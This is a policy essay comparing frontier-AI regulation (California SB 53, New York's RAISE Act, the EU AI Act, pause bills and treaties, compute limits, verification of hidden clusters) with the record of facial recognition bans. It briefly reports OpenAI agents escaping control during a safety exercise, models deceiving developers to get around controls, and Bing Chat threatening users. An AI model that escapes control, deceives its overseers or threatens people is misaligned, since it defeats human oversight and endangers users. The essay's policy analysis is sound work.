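A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it would comply.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. No injuries have been reported from OpenAI's runaway agents, which escaped during a safety exercise. Whether OpenAI had to report the escape, one of the best-known failures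 of control so far, would therefore depend on what the exercise was designed to test.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for amendments that replaced this ban with duties modeled on California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

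The European Union's AI Act has more force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. According to Forkast, the Commission has used its powers to request information from more than 30 AI companies. These requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found anyone in breach of the law.

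The amount of computing that triggers each law or proposal makes them easier to compare.

| Training operations | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's treaty requires approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 | MIRI's treaty forbids the training run |
| 10^25 | The Sanders–Casar bill pauses development; the EU requires tests and risk reduction |
| 10^26 | California and New York require a published framework and incident reports |

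The EU's rules and the Sanders–Casar bill use the same threshold, so they single out largely the same models for attention. But they reflect different views on whether developers can make those models safe enough while continuing to build them.

Some federal bills would require more than California does without stopping development. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley, with one cosponsor from each party. It would make developers submit advanced systems to testing by the Department of Energy and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company that refused for a month would owe at least $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a violation.

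### The case for institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put much more effort into preparing society for powerful AI than into stopping it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to reorganize its work, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

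They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. AI is improving fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and they see a widening gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. They want to reform institutions to cope with AI, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defense. Building resilience could mean fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it, or having laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. Such measures help protect people regardless of who builds the dangerous model, even if the developer ignores every law.

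MIRI's proposal answers that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defense against them. Even where defense eventually wins, AI may be able to break into important systems before anyone has finished securing them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

Each argument is plausible for a different kind of danger. Resilience works best when harm has to spread through society, because there is time to notice it and respond. It protects much less against a system that escapes from a laboratory and can outthink the people trying to contain it. How much to rely on resilience therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks such a system is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's evidence about slow-moving hospitals and businesses does not settle that question.

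### Promises to stop if safety falls behind

A middle option between pausing now and not pausing at all is to stop only if a condition set in advance by a developer or a law is met. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, is open to something like this in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes the Sanders–Casar bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

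AI companies made the best-known conditional promises to pause, and Anthropic's has weakened over time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 2, in October 2024, set specific capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. It still provided for a pause in training if Anthropic could not secure a model adequately, but it allowed temporary substitutes for missing safeguards. Anthropic also said it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without comparable protection.

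Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause development even if competitors continued. It separates what Anthropic itself will do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and puts more weight on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

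Seven months later, the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the company had already replaced, and said the bill would hold companies to their word. It also quoted promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not operate safely. That change by Anthropic supports the sponsors' larger argument, since a company can rewrite a promise it wrote itself. But it also supports Kaplan's point that a promise to stop unilaterally becomes harder to keep once competitors are close behind.

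### Agreeing on where to stop

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a November 30 essay by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They propose that labs all stop at a series of agreed capability limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost".

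An industry-wide limit on AI models needs a measure that every company uses. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training (pretraining). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

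The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. When the loss reached about 0.76, models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell only a fifth, from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a limit would need to be precise to within a few percent to separate very different models.

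Pachocki's measure has some advantages. It has fallen fairly steadily as models improved, and a lab can check it before the later training that turns a model into a product. Under the proposal, labs would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. But each lab would score itself, and neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's loss curve and pointed out that the labs' scores are not comparable, because each lab tests on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a lab with a lot of it would reach a common limit sooner than another lab with an equally capable model. A limit would also give labs a reason to score badly, unlike an ordinary benchmark, and a lab could worsen its score by adding messy code to the test.

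Kaplan's more serious objection is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. If labs kept to a limit on pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

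Kaplan's post raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the labs. This would help with the scoring problem, since the same people could run the same tests at each lab, but it would not make every developer join. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, OpenAI will probably find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to slow down.

### The answer to China

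President Donald Trump gives a simple argument against any halt to frontier AI development. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said at the United Nations in September 2026, promising to keep the United States ahead of China. He also opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. To address this objection, the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. However, the American pause would begin immediately, with or without an agreement from China.

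MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A new Cabinet department would probably need longer than that to hire staff and write rules, so Chinese developers could reach the frontier before the American pause ended. Sanders and Casar could reply that a lead is worth little if the winner cannot control what it builds, but that reply assumes Chinese developers would also stop or would fail on their own.

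MIRI's treaty avoids the problem by requiring both countries to stop and letting each verify the other's compliance. It would also need to include other countries, because the drafters expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures that build confidence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which could be such a step.

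Supporters of procedural rules can more easily answer the concern about losing a race, because publishing a safety framework takes little of a company's time. California's law would hardly affect who wins. For the same reason, it might do little if the race itself became dangerous.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Even those modest state laws may not last. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept "onerous" ones.

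Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and that the burden falls hardest on small companies. This argument applies better to AI laws in general than to the frontier laws, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. California follows the same logic within its own borders, since SB 53 blocks cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

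State laws are less useful in principle to people who want a pause, because a state cannot stop development elsewhere. But they still have reason to defend those laws while Congress does nothing. The Future of Life Institute, which organized both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, began a campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in February 2026.

A federal law could also replace the state laws with something stronger. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* summarizes a bill to eliminate what its full title calls "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill would require developers to take care in designing and operating AI to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which is a broader duty than publishing a plan. Its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, led the successful effort in 2025 to remove the ten-year block on state laws. If Congress instead overrode the state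 laws without replacing them, American frontier developers would have to follow the EU's rules for models they offer in Europe. In the United States, they would mostly have to follow their own frameworks, which they can rewrite.

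## What the facial recognition record can tell us about frontier AI

When only three American cities had banned facial recognition, *Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) called for bans and moratoria on other emerging technologies, especially those using AI. Toyama, who studies technology's effects on society, wanted companies to get permission before releasing anything powerful, partly because digital tools are so easy to copy that they can't be taken back. Virginia and New Orleans passed their bans later and then repealed them.

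Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* collected lessons from those repeals. Ashley Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation recommended writing general privacy and security rules before the next technology arrives. Ben Ewen-Campen, a council member in Somerville, Massachusetts, had preferred to block facial recognition quickly and work out detailed rules later. Both were discussing tools that a police department might buy.

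The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser make a broader comparison in *We've Been Here Before*, using forensic technologies in American courts, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA as precedents for governing AI. They accept that no precedent is a perfect match, and think the differences are useful too. Nobody seems to have compared facial recognition laws with frontier AI feature by feature, so most of the judgments that follow are inferences from the two sets of evidence rather than published findings.

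### Who can supply it

People got around city bans on facial recognition mainly because someone outside the city could always run the search. Frontier training is different because it depends on chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this concentration: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, ASML alone makes the lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Governments that controlled those companies could stop a training run by cutting off the supply of chips.

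The advantage lasts only until a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. It also cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A law against using last year's capabilities would therefore be at least as easy to evade as San Francisco's ban.

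Followers with a lag of 93 days could take longer than that to catch up with a paused leader, because they learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a country six months behind that at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the frontier. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from those ideas as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. The inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that MIRI's estimate of six months for a Chinese company to catch up may be too short.

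The motive for evasion also differs. A San Francisco officer who asked Daly City for a search might solve a case and risked little. A government that secretly trained a dangerous system would itself be exposed to the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues formally that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is great enough relative to the other stakes. But this self-interest only restrains leaders who believe in the danger.

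### What an inspector could see

A large training run is easier to detect than a face search, which takes seconds and may leave no trace except an entry in someone else's log. The training run needs a building full of chips that give off heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Smaller clusters are harder to identify, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

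Whether that is good enough depends on how much training the law forbids. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach various limits, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that peak.

| Training limit (operations) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |
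| 10^26 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years |
| Could satellites find it? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Usually, unless its owner hides it |

MIRI's proposed treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster too small for satellites to detect could reach in a month. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a secret run of that size would need a huge facility. A low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is much harder to enforce. Any limit will also have to fall over time as training methods improve.

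Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, so the main worry is chips hidden before the agreement began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 would be 0.1% of those. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

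They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The biggest weakness of the city bans was that San Francisco has no power to demand its neighbors' search logs. MIRI's proposed treaty would give inspectors that kind of power, though Scher and colleagues concede that this could leak sensitive information.

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for someone to respond. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a cheater who starts later can move faster. In the example, a secret project would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. If both verifiably continue safety research, the agreement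 lasts about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. MIRI expects its conditions for lifting a halt to take decades, so it would need something to slow the shrinking of this warning time, such as a cap on chip production. Facial recognition bans don't have this problem, because an illegal search does no more damage in the sixth year of a ban than in the first.

Research on better training methods is nearly as hard to detect as a face search. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two recent models. That is below even the 16-chip threshold for monitoring in MIRI's treaty. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes far more computing, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect the research.

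Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, sting operations and AI systems that review a company's code. Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects and suggests copying an American financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The facial recognition record supports relying on insiders, since anonymous leaks helped expose Austin's searches.

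Scher guesses informally that making such research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A reduction that large is at least believable, since the known searches in San Francisco and Austin came to less than 1% of what New York's rate would predict. However, a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one secret project succeeded, while a city can tolerate a handful of illegal searches.

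### Switching it off

San Diego shut down its license plate readers within a week of the council's vote. A company could withdraw a hosted model even faster, since such a model runs only on computers the company controls. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026, three days after unveiling it, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot clearly controlled access to the model, but a company that shut down such a popular product for safety reasons would lose customers to its rivals.

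The opposite of San Diego's lesson applies to AI models whose weights have been released. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the model online on October 23 and promised to release its weights by November 4. The company could have withdrawn the model completely only before that release, a period of at most twelve days. After a release, other people hold copies and can remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

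These models can already do damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another downloadable model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. If that ability proves too dangerous, a council vote cannot remove it from the copies people have already downloaded.

Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had ended with an organization giving up the system, usually after deploying it. In each of those campaigns, someone had authority over the system and could be persuaded or compelled to act. Nobody has that authority over an AI model whose weights have been copied onto thousands of hard drives. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, they could spread in the same way. Toyama gives the example of hacking tools that the US National Security Agency developed, which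 other countries later used in cyberattacks.

### Naming what to forbid

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome. Enforcing a ban on a capability requires testing systems in advance. A ban on a use requires monitoring what people do, and a ban on an outcome depends on incident reports and liability. San Francisco mostly banned a use, which is fairly easy to check. The Sanders–Casar bill's "precursor" traits are capabilities, so systems would have to be tested for them in advance.

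The capabilities of a general-purpose model are harder to test than those of facial recognition software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that software built for one task has an obvious test. NIST can give a face-matching algorithm photographs of known people and count the mistakes, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, and the questions in standard tests often bear little resemblance to the work people give it. Its many uses share little beyond technical features, such as the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of any particular harm.

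Wang and colleagues therefore want laws to target uses and their effects. This approach would preserve much of the clarity of a facial recognition ban, and it suits harms such as fraud. It is poorly suited to fears about losing control of AI, because a system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, before anyone has put it to use. A limit on training computation is crude, but it applies early enough to address that possibility.

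The people applying the rule also have to understand what it covers. *Governing* reports that New Orleans considered requiring a judge's approval for facial recognition searches, but the judges refused because they did not understand the technology well enough. An official deciding whether a model could "greatly accelerate" AI research would face a much harder question. A bright line therefore has a much weaker practical advantage for frontier AI. Compute limits keep that advantage, but only by regulating a proxy for the danger.

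### What a pause could teach

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long global moratorium during which people could still apply narrow AI to biology and medicine. The list of permitted activities would grow as understanding improved. Researchers could study existing models in detail, including how to interpret their internal workings and how to contain a model that might be working against its users. Biologists used their 1974 pause in a similar way.

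During a pause, researchers could not find out whether a method that works on today's models would still work on a much stronger one. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. That figure assumes that lessons from weaker models carry over in full to stronger ones, which many supporters of a pause doubt. A pause might teach people a great deal about making current systems safe but very little about superintelligence.

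A city that pauses its use of facial recognition can also learn from places that continue using it, whereas a worldwide halt to frontier training would leave no one else to learn from. Learning is therefore a weaker reason for a temporary stop in frontier AI.

Continuing to use a technology can also leave its dangers undetected. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. They argue that missing evidence is a reason to regulate how developers work, because such rules can produce the evidence. But the incomplete reports from New Orleans's police show that someone outside the regulated organization has to keep the records.

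### Companies that write their own rules

The facial recognition record applies most directly to frontier AI on the question of self-regulation. New York's police and Anthropic each wrote the safety standards for a technology they wanted to keep using or building. The police responded to a disclosure law with policies too vague to be informative, and Anthropic replaced its promise to pause when it became inconvenient.

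Outsiders can learn less about a company than about a police force. Public records requests exposed breaches in Austin and New Orleans, but a private laboratory generally does not have to answer them. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. But anyone with an account can probe a hosted model, and researchers can examine the internals of a model whose weights have been released. That is a benefit of releasing weights, although by then the model can no longer be withdrawn.

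Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from their cases that self-policing by experts is never enough. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. Some refused, and Szilard had no way to compel them. Soviet physicists noticed that fewer American papers were appearing, took this as confirmation that fission mattered, and pressed their government harder. Rivals could draw a similar conclusion if an AI laboratory quietly stopped publishing.

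The Cambridge biologists worked under firmer outside control, since the city threatened to ban their research if its review board could not agree on acceptable rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit those rules with building the public trust that helped Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry. The rules can also be seen as having entrenched the technology, which was fortunate because the work turned out to be fairly safe.

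Kaminski's argument is about AI in general, so she would expect AI laws to entrench the technology too. She adds that the light version of risk regulation lacks the feedback that lawsuits by injured people provide. California's SB 53 lacks that feedback, because only the attorney general can seek penalties. But frontier AI was an enormous industry before any of these laws took effect. As with facial recognition, it is probably hard to remove far more because people rely on it than because of the rules.

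### The value of waiting, for hosted and released models

The model of waiting can show how much it matters whether a system is hosted or released. With the same invented numbers as before, deploying under rules is worth 18*q* and waiting is worth 8*s*, where *q* is the chance of withdrawing a harmful system in time and *s* is the chance that a pause reveals whether a system is harmful.

Suppose *q* is 0.8 for a well-secured hosted model whose owner is willing to shut it down, and 0.4 if theft or commercial pressure often interferes. For released weights, *q* is 0. Suppose *s* is 0.25 if pause research transfers poorly to new models and 0.75 if it transfers well.

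| Model | *q* | Deploying | Waiting, *s* = 0.25 | Waiting, *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, secure | 0.8 | 14.4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hosted, hard to shut down | 0.4 | 7.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Released weights | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

On these numbers, rules are better than a pause for both hosted models, and a pause is better than releasing weights. For a developer who wants to release weights, hosting the model first and releasing it only if it proves harmless is better still, and is worth 14.4 with secure hosting. Immediate release would match that only if open access brought a benefit of 17.2 per period instead of the assumed 10. Kimi K3.1 Pro was hosted for twelve days, which is probably too short to learn much.

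The answer changes for the harm that MIRI fears. If the chance of harm is 10% instead of 20%, but the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, deploying under rules is worth 19 − 999(1 − *q*) and waiting is worth 9*s*. Rules beat waiting only if *q* is above roughly 0.98 or 0.99, depending on *s*. Even a permanent ban, worth 0, is better than rules if *q* is below 0.98. What we would learn from a pause therefore hardly affects the decision when the harm is this large, though it matters a good deal for ordinary harms.

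Even perfect withdrawal might not be enough to justify deployment. If a harmful system has a 2% chance of doing its damage in the first period, before anyone can react, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20, more than deployment's maximum value of 19.

A harm of 10,000 can make almost any stop look sensible, so the decision must also depend on how likely the harm is. Someone who puts that probability at one in 100,000 expects a loss of at most 0.1 and should deploy. The model also assumes that a stop applies to everyone. A country that pauses alone gives up the benefit and may still suffer the harm from someone else's system.

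### Why the comparison may fail altogether

None of the facial recognition laws tried to stop anyone from developing the technology. While San Francisco's police were forbidden to use it, companies kept improving it and NIST kept testing it. A pause on frontier AI would stop development, so the record contains no example of such a measure. The cities were also mostly regulating their own employees, whereas a pause would have to bind some of the world's richest companies and at least one rival government. Discovering a breach three years late was tolerable for the cities, but it might not be under a pause.

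Someone persuaded by this argument would look for precedents elsewhere. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Those cases at least concern whether to build a technology.

The objection rules out using the facial recognition record to predict whether a halt to training would hold. It is much weaker against comparisons with the laws that California, New York and the EU have passed, which mostly require organizations to assess themselves and report their own failures. Police departments have done that for years, with known results. When New York starts collecting incident reports from AI developers in 2027, somebody should check them the way reporters checked the New Orleans police, by comparing the companies' reports with evidence from other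 sources.
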